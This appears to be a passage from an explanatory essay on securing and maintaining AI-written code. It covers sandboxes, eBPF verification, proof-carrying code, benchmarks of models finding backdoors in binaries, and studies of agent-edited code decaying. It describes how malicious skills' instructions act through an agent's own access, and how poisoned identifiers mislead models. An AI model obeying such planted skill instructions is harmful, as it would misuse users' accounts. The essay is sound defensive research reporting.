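A sandbox gives a stronger guarantee because it works the same way whoever wrote the program. One common type uses WebAssembly, a compact format for programs that browsers and many servers can run. A WebAssembly program gets its own block of memory and can call only the functions that the surrounding software provides. It can't open a file or contact a server unless one of those functions lets it.

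The shop's agent could give the invoice routine the text of one invoice and accept back only an amount and an account number. A secret trigger then couldn't make the routine copy the customer list or send anything to its author. The routine could still return the wrong bank account, and the agent would pay the thief. The agent should compare the account with the one it already has for that supplier. This check takes one line of code and works whatever the trigger is.

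Skills often run without such limits. Liu, Chen and colleagues note that an installed skill typically has all the user's privileges. A sandbox can confine a skill's scripts but not its instructions, which the agent carries out with its own access to email and files. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that a malicious skill can in this way act through accounts the agent is already logged in to. In the 157 confirmed skills, 84.2% of the weaknesses were in the instructions. An agent avoids this problem if it accepts programs but not instructions from strangers, and runs those programs in a sandbox.

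### Rejecting unsafe programs before they run

Some programs have to run where a sandbox would be too slow. Linux, for example, lets users add small programs to its kernel for tasks such as filtering network traffic. These programs use a format called eBPF. A fault in one could crash the computer or expose its memory, so a verifier examines each program before it runs.

The verifier follows the paths a program could take and keeps track of the values each variable could have. If a program reads item *i* from a list of ten, the verifier rejects it unless the program first makes sure that *i* is between 0 and 9. It also rejects programs that it can't show will finish. A secret trigger can't hide an out-of-range read or an endless loop from the verifier, because it checks all possible inputs together instead of trying them one at a time.

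The verifier is so strict that it rejects some safe programs because it can't prove they are safe. It is also a large and complicated program that belongs to the trusted base, and researchers have found bugs in it that let unsafe programs through.

### Making the sender prove that a program is safe

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed proof-carrying code, in which the receiver publishes a safety policy and the sender does the hard part, supplying a machine-checked proof that the program obeys it. This is close to what de Moura now wants for AI-written software, except that Necula and Lee's proofs covered safety and didn't show that a program did its job.

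Their first example is a program that adds 1 to a number in a table belonging to the operating system. Each entry in the table has a tag, followed eight bytes later by the number. When the system starts the program, it puts the address of the tag in r0, one of the processor's small storage places, which are called registers. It also makes these promises:

- r0 contains a valid address;
- the program may read the tag and the number;
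- the program may write to the number if the tag isn't 0.

The program has seven instructions. The system works out what must be true before each one, starting from the last line and going upwards.

| Line | Instruction | Effect | What must be true beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `ADDQ r0, 8, r1` | Put the number's address in r1 | r0 + 8 and r0 + 8 − 8 are readable; if the value at r0 + 8 − 8 isn't 0, r0 + 8 is writable |
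| 2 | `LDQ r0, 8(r0)` | Load the number into r0 | r0 + 8 and r1 − 8 are readable; if the value at r1 − 8 isn't 0, r1 is writable |
| 3 | `LDQ r2, -8(r1)` | Load the tag into r2 | r1 − 8 is readable; if the value at r1 − 8 isn't 0, r1 is writable |
| 4 | `ADDQ r0, 1, r0` | Add 1 to the number | If r2 isn't 0, r1 is writable |
| 5 | `BEQ r2, L1` | Go to line 7 if the tag is 0 | If r2 isn't 0, r1 is writable |
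| 6 | `STQ r0, 0(r1)` | Write the number back | r1 is writable |
| 7 | `RET` | Finish | Nothing |

The sender has to prove that the system's promises imply the condition for line 1. The main step is r0 + 8 − 8 = r0. In 64-bit arithmetic this holds only if r0 started with a valid 64-bit value, which is why that is one of the system's promises. The rest of the condition is then that the program may read the number and the tag, and may write to the number if the tag isn't 0. These are exactly the system's other promises.

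The program and its proof together take 340 bytes. When they arrive, the system works out the condition the proof must establish again from the program's own bytes, so the sender can't substitute an easier one. It then checks the proof. The check took 1.4 milliseconds on a 1996 computer, and the checker was about five pages of C.

Suppose an attacker removes line 5, so that the program writes to the number even when the tag is 0. The condition is now that r0 + 8 is always writable. The system doesn't guarantee that, so no valid proof exists and the system rejects the program. If the attacker instead changes line 4 to add 1,000, the condition stays the same and the original proof still works. The policy restricts which memory the program may use, but not which number it writes there. A policy of this kind would also allow the invoice routine that returns the wrong bank account.

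Necula and Lee also wrote four filters that select network packets, and compared them with other ways of running such filters safely. Checking the proofs took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds, after which the filters ran without safety checks. They were about ten times as fast as filters for BPF, the forerunner of eBPF, which used an interpreter with checks at every step. They were also about 25% faster than filters with extra instructions to guard each use of memory, a form of sandbox. For one filter, the time saved made up for the time spent checking the proof after 1,200 packets compared with BPF, and after 28,000 compared with the sandbox. The researchers' network carried about 1,000 packets per second at the time.

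The main obstacle in 1996 was producing the proofs. Necula and Lee's tool sometimes needed a person's help, even though the filters had no loops. Claude's proofs about 123 libraries suggest that this obstacle is now much smaller, since they establish a similar kind of safety for far larger programs. The sender has to produce a proof only once, and every receiver can check it. Proof-carrying code is therefore the best of these defences for programs that strangers exchange, provided the receiver can state precisely what the program must not do. It can't help with a skill made of English instructions, because there is no exact definition of what the agent will do with them.

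### Finding back doors in compiled programs

Very few programs come with a proof, so the receiver may have to search the code for malicious behavior. The software company Quesma tested how well models do this when they have only the compiled program. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) added back doors to open-source network software, such as web servers, and gave agents the binaries along with decompilers and similar tools. In most tasks, the agent had to detect the back door and locate it.

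Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* lists results for 26 models released up to early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, finding the back door 49% of the time. GPT-5.2-Codex found it 46% of the time at its highest effort setting and 9% at its default setting.

Across the models, 28% of the tests on clean programs produced a false alarm. The rate was 17% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0% for GPT-5.2-Codex at high effort. The 0% result is encouraging but not very precise, because the benchmark has only 33 tasks in total, across all kinds.

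In one successful case, Claude Opus 4.5 took five minutes to find code in a web server that ran commands from a stranger. It noticed that part of the server could start other programs, and traced which code used that ability. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and saw that it ran commands, but decided this was probably a normal feature without checking where the commands came from.

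Grabowski and colleagues say that a skilled person could have found these back doors fairly easily, so a determined attacker would probably hide one better. Models have improved since then. In Chacón Sartori's November study, Claude Opus 5.5 made nearly all the requested changes to small binaries correctly, which requires a good understanding of machine code. But those files were thousands of times smaller than Quesma's, and nobody had tried to mislead the model.

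Grabowski and colleagues want a false-alarm rate below 0.001%, and a market does need a very low rate. Suppose 16 of 10,000 programs are malicious, as in the study by Liu, Chen and colleagues. A tool that finds 49% of malicious programs and wrongly flags 28% of harmless ones would catch about eight of the 16 and raise about 2,800 false alarms, more than anyone would have time to investigate.

An agent deciding whether to use a single program can tolerate false alarms much better, because it can reject the program and write its own, losing only the work the program would have saved. Missed attacks are a more serious problem for it, since a tool that misses half of all back doors gives little protection against an attacker who can try twice.

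Detection works better when the receiver has source code and an earlier version to compare. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) describes LILY, a tool that examines new releases of programs such as PHP and Sudo. The releases differed from earlier ones by about 1,600 to 2.1 million lines. LILY reduced each comparison to between 1 and 12 lines for a person to read, and every report included code that revealed the back door. A company could use this to check updates to a routine it already trusts, but the first program from a stranger has no earlier version to compare it with.

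## Whether code that nobody reads can be maintained

A company that has accepted a program will eventually have to change it, because tax rates rise, customers want new features and faults are found. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites an estimate that maintenance makes up about 70% of the total cost of software. Programmers adopted short functions and descriptive names largely to make this work easier for people. If agents do all the editing, these habits are worth keeping only if they help agents.

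### Clean and messy versions of the same program

The most direct test is *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, May 2026), which gave an agent the same tasks on clean and messy versions of six programs. For three private programs, agents made clean code messy by copying logic, merging short functions into long ones and adding code that never ran. For three public programs, agents cleaned up messier code. The two versions of each program passed the same tests, or nearly the same. SonarQube, a code analyser, found 94 problems in the clean version of one program and 2,825 in the messy version.

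The 33 tasks described what the program should do without naming any files. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted each task ten times on each version, for 660 trials in all. Hidden tests then checked the results. The table shows how the figures differed for cleaner code compared with messier code.

| Tasks | Number | Tests passed | Input tokens | Returns to files already edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
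| Changes across several modules | 14 | −2.6 points | −10.7% | −50.8% |
| Changes in one complicated function or class | 13 | +0.1 points | +1.8% | −20.2% |
| All, including six simple control tasks | 33 | −0.9 points | −7.1% | −33.8% |

The agent passed about 91% of the tests on clean code and 92% on messy code, a negligible difference, but it wrote 8.5% fewer tokens on clean code.

In the messy version of one program, two functions each contained a list of cases several hundred lines long. The clean version replaced each list with about ten named helper functions, so the agent could search for the right one by name, and it read 35% fewer tokens on a task in that program. In another program, the clean-up left the complicated part alone and split the code around it into more functions, and the agent read 8% more tokens on a task there.

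Results varied a lot around these averages. When the agent repeated a task ten times on the same code, the run with the most input tokens typically used 2.5 times as many as the run with the fewest. The agent used fewer input tokens on clean code in only 16 of the 27 non-control tasks. Trivedi and Schmitt also work for SonarSource, which sells SonarQube, and they chose the programs and wrote the tasks themselves. But SonarSource is unlikely to have wanted the result on pass rates, which makes that result easier to believe.

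The study is weak evidence about machine-oriented code, because even the messy versions were ordinary Java and Python. It does suggest that teams should distinguish layout from structure. A converter that strips spaces and line breaks leaves functions and names intact, so a team can save tokens on both layout and structure. The study tested only single changes, so it doesn't show whether the savings grow or disappear over a year of edits.

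### Health scores and missing names

Companies sell scores that are supposed to show how easy code is to change. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one of these scores, CodeHealth, also predicts how well models edit code. CodeHealth rates a file from 1 to 10 and deducts points for problems such as deep nesting and duplication. Models had to tidy up short contest programs without changing what the programs did, and the table shows how often the results still passed their tests.

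| Model | Healthy code (9 or more) | Less healthy code |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 80.7% | 72.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 84.0% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 96.2% | 94.8% |

The last two differences could be due to chance. Even for the weaker models, the score was a poor guide to individual programs. Given one program that a model broke and another that it tidied successfully, a prediction based on the score, the program's length and the model's own uncertainty would pick out the broken one 54% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two of the four researchers work for CodeScene, which owns the score, so they had no reason to play down its value.

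Names seem to matter more, at least for working out what code is for. In Le, Pham and colleagues' *When Names Disappear* (2025), GPT-4o recognised a program as the game Minesweeper, but with the program's names replaced by meaningless ones, it only described updates to a grid line by line. Across a set of such programs, the score for its summaries fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. The drop was much smaller for contest programs, whose variables mostly had names like `a` and `n` already.

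Predicting what a short function returns is a different skill. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared small models with 50 computer science students on 20 functions. These are the results for the students and the two best models.

| Version of the function | Students | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.5% | 63.8% | 45.0% |
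| Meaningless names | 38.7% | 64.2% | 44.0% |
| Misleading names | 38.0% | 51.8% | 34.2% |
| Steps rearranged behind extra control code | 34.2% | 57.0% | 37.6% |

Meaningless names barely affected these two models' scores, but misleading names lowered them by 11 to 12 points. Current models are far stronger, and Claude Opus 5.5 can edit small binaries that contain no variable names. But wrong names may still mislead a better model. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed obscured code.

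Misleading names could become a problem in code that only agents edit. Suppose a function called `apply_discount` starts charging for delivery as well, and no agent renames it. Later agents may trust the old name, and no human reads the code who might notice the mismatch.

### When agents keep building on their own code

Each change can also leave the code a little harder to change next time. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents write 36 programs over a total of 196 stages. One program first had to search Python files, then handle other languages, and later make corrections automatically. At each stage, the agent received a new specification and the code from the previous stage, but no record of its earlier reasoning.

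To measure decay, Orlanski and colleagues gave each function a weight:

weight = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code).

They then calculated

erosion = weight of functions with more than 10 paths ÷ weight of all functions.

Suppose a program has one function with 16 paths and 100 lines, and two functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each. The weights are 160, 20 and 20, so the erosion is 160 ÷ 200 = 80%.

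Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the histories of 473 open-source projects. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 let the main function grow from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, partly by repeating nearly the same lines for each new option. Average erosion was 68% in the agents' code and 34% in the open-source projects. The comparison of averages is a little unfair, because the agents were told only to solve the problem, while many of the projects had been tidied for years.

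Telling GPT 5.5 to avoid wordy and over-engineered code lowered its average erosion from 49% to 21%, but it also lowered the share of stages at which the program passed every test from 14.8% to 9.2%. For most models, such instructions made the initial code better but didn't stop it from degrading.

None of the 15 models scored higher than 14.8%. The measure is harsh because the agents never saw the tests and one early mistake could count against every later stage. The last stages also cost, on average, more than twice as much as the first. But later stages may be harder, so the experiment doesn't show that messy code caused the failures.

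In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these two explanations. They took sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects and had agents attempt each change after the first twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from the agent's own earlier work. The table shows how often the result passed the new tests and all the earlier ones.

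| State of the agent's own earlier code | Cases | Starting from developers' code | Starting from the agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

When the agents' earlier code worked, it was as good a starting point as the developers' code. The 1.9% is low partly because old failures count until someone repairs them, and the agents couldn't see the failing tests. But faulty code also made the agents 7.6 percentage points less likely to complete the new task, even when old failures weren't counted. In one case, an agent split a text into lines incorrectly, then copied the mistake into the next feature.

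The practical lesson is to keep every old test and run it after each change, which matters more for agents than tidy code does, at least over three changes. An agent can still pass the tests with a fix that is too narrow. Asked to make a scheduling program work with a newer version of Python, one agent replaced an outdated command only where the task needed it, while the developer had made the old command work throughout the file. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next, but code added later also used the old command, and only the developer's version could run it.

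*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, June 2026) found that model-written code can be harder for models to change, even when it passes its tests. The researchers deleted functions from existing projects and had four models rewrite them. Each model then had to make a further change, starting either from its own version or from the original. The models did worse with their own versions in 12 of 16 combinations of model and task set, by up to 13.1 points.

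The model's changes to how the program checked its input or handled errors were a better clue to the gap than the length and complexity of the rewritten functions, which didn't explain it. Familiarity may also have contributed, because the original projects were probably in the models' training data. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) found that agents relied on familiar features of well-known projects and put more effort into exploring when these were missing. The models in Patel and colleagues' study were also older than those Pan, Zhang and colleagues used.

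Records from real projects don't yet settle whether code that nobody reads can be maintained. Rahman and colleagues followed 854,139 lines of code in 215 projects. Code from agents that a developer supervised, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to stay unchanged longer than human code. For Devin, an agent that works alone, the comparison depended on how they measured survival. Code can last because it works or because people are afraid to change it. More importantly, people made most of the later changes to the agents' code, so these projects show little about what happens when only agents edit.

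### Writing the program again instead of changing it

A team could avoid the decay by never editing the code. It would update the specification and tests when its needs changed, and have an agent write a new program each time. The specification would then be the agent's input, as source code is a compiler's.

Regenerating code instead of maintaining it is attractive for small routines. The one in *Compiled AI* took 9,600 tokens to write, so replacing it would cost very little. Carlini's C compiler cost nearly $20,000, so regenerating it to add one feature would be expensive. Regeneration also loses three things that maintenance normally keeps.

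The biggest loss is behaviour that users rely on but nobody wrote down. Suppose a shop's program exports its customers in the order they signed up, because it stores them that way, and an accountant's spreadsheet depends on that order. The specification is only "export all customers". A new program that lists them alphabetically would pass every test and break the spreadsheet. Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, is that with enough users, somebody will depend on anything a program observably does.

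Patel and colleagues' experiment is close to regeneration on a small scale. The models' new functions passed all the existing tests, yet some rejected input that the originals accepted, or returned an empty value where the originals reported an error. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 30 accepted changes that agents had made to speed up real software. Such changes should normally leave a program's results alone, but 14 of the 30 also altered its behaviour on inputs that no test covered.

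Differential testing can reveal many of these differences if the team keeps the old program. Someone then has to decide which ones matter, and a large program may produce thousands. Editing the old program avoids most of this work because code the agent doesn't change usually behaves as before.

A new program may also misread data that the old one stored. If the old program recorded a 50-euro order as `50` and the new one records totals in cents, the new program will read the old order as 50 cents. Both programs satisfy the specification "store the total". The specification therefore has to include the data format and instructions for converting existing records, and the tests have to include data that earlier versions wrote.

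The team also loses repeatability, because the model may write a different program next time and the tool around it may have changed too. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) reports that popular coding tools averaged 10 to 18 releases a week and that most update themselves or press users to update. Saving each generated program solves part of this, because the team can run the old one again. But the old program's record in use doesn't carry over to a replacement. Every past fault also needs its own test, or it may return in the next version.

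Regeneration therefore suits a routine that has an exact specification and few users, and stores no data. A hotel booking system is a poor candidate, even if an agent could write one overnight.

### Finding a fault at night

Suppose the shop's checkout stops taking payments at three in the morning. In a traditional team, the engineer on duty may have reviewed the code or can wake the colleague who wrote it. If nobody has read the code, nobody on the team knows how it works, so the engineer will probably ask an agent to investigate. The agent can read much faster than a person, but it also starts with no memory of the program.

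Names help connect a complaint to the code behind it. *Test Case Generation from Bug Reports via Large Language Models* (2025) reports how often StarCoder, an early coding model, wrote tests that reproduced reported bugs. Its success rate fell from 24.1% to 6.9% when meaningless strings replaced the names in the code. A current agent would do far better, but if a customer complains about a discount and nothing in the code is called a discount, any agent has to find the relevant code some other way.

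Logs, the records a program writes as it runs, can supply some of what is missing. For each failure, they should show which version ran, what input it received and which step went wrong. In one of Trivedi and Schmitt's tasks, an agent had to make Genie, a program that starts computing jobs, record which step went wrong. Genie already recorded that a launch had failed, but not whether the fault lay in saving the request, choosing a machine or starting the job. The agent had to add one label from a fixed list for each step. If an error passed through several layers of code, the label had to name the step where the error began.

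A team has to ask for such records before anything breaks, because an agent that only has to pass tests may leave them out. The team should also test that errors reach the log. When a program replaces an error with an empty value, as some of the models' rewritten functions did, the log may show nothing, and the fault appears days later as a wrong total.

The quickest repair is often to roll back to the previous version. Nobody has to understand the fault first, which makes rollback especially useful for unread code. The team needs to have kept the exact program and its settings, not just the specification, and the old version must still be able to read the data. If a new version of a checkout program has stored a 50-euro order as `5000` cents, an old version that expects euros will treat it as 5,000 euros. A careful team therefore has the new version write both formats until the team is confident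 it won't need to roll back. Rollback can't undo a payment that has already gone to the wrong account, so the team needs a separate record of such actions to reverse them.

Teams that don't read their code report some encouraging results but little about diagnosing failures. Neither StrongDM nor the two-person team that merged 931 changes in November has shown whether it finds the cause of a failure faster or slower than a team that reads its code.

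*Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) gives a more detailed account of a 108,000-line multiplayer simulation. Claude Code wrote all of the code in 70 days of part-time work, directed by Vasilopoulos, whose background is mainly in chemistry. Because the agents lack memory, the project also has about 26,200 lines of notes for them, nearly a quarter the length of the code. The notes include tables of symptoms, causes and remedies from past faults. For example, if players' computers get different results for a critical hit, one of them may be using its local clock instead of the shared one.

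Agents used the notes on saved data more than any others. The program keeps permanent data, such as a player's gold, separate from temporary effects, and mixing them up would corrupt saved games. Agents consulted these notes in 74 sessions over four weeks, and Vasilopoulos reports no faults in saving during that time. This is one project with no comparison group, so the notes may not fully explain the result.

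A person still had to intervene when the notes were inadequate. Before the project had notes on sending messages between players' screens, an agent had used a fast but unreliable method for every message. When the network lost a message that a shop had closed, the shop stayed on the screen. Using a reliable method for everything fixed this but overloaded the network with cursor movements, which were sent 60 times a second. Vasilopoulos worked out by hand which messages needed which method.
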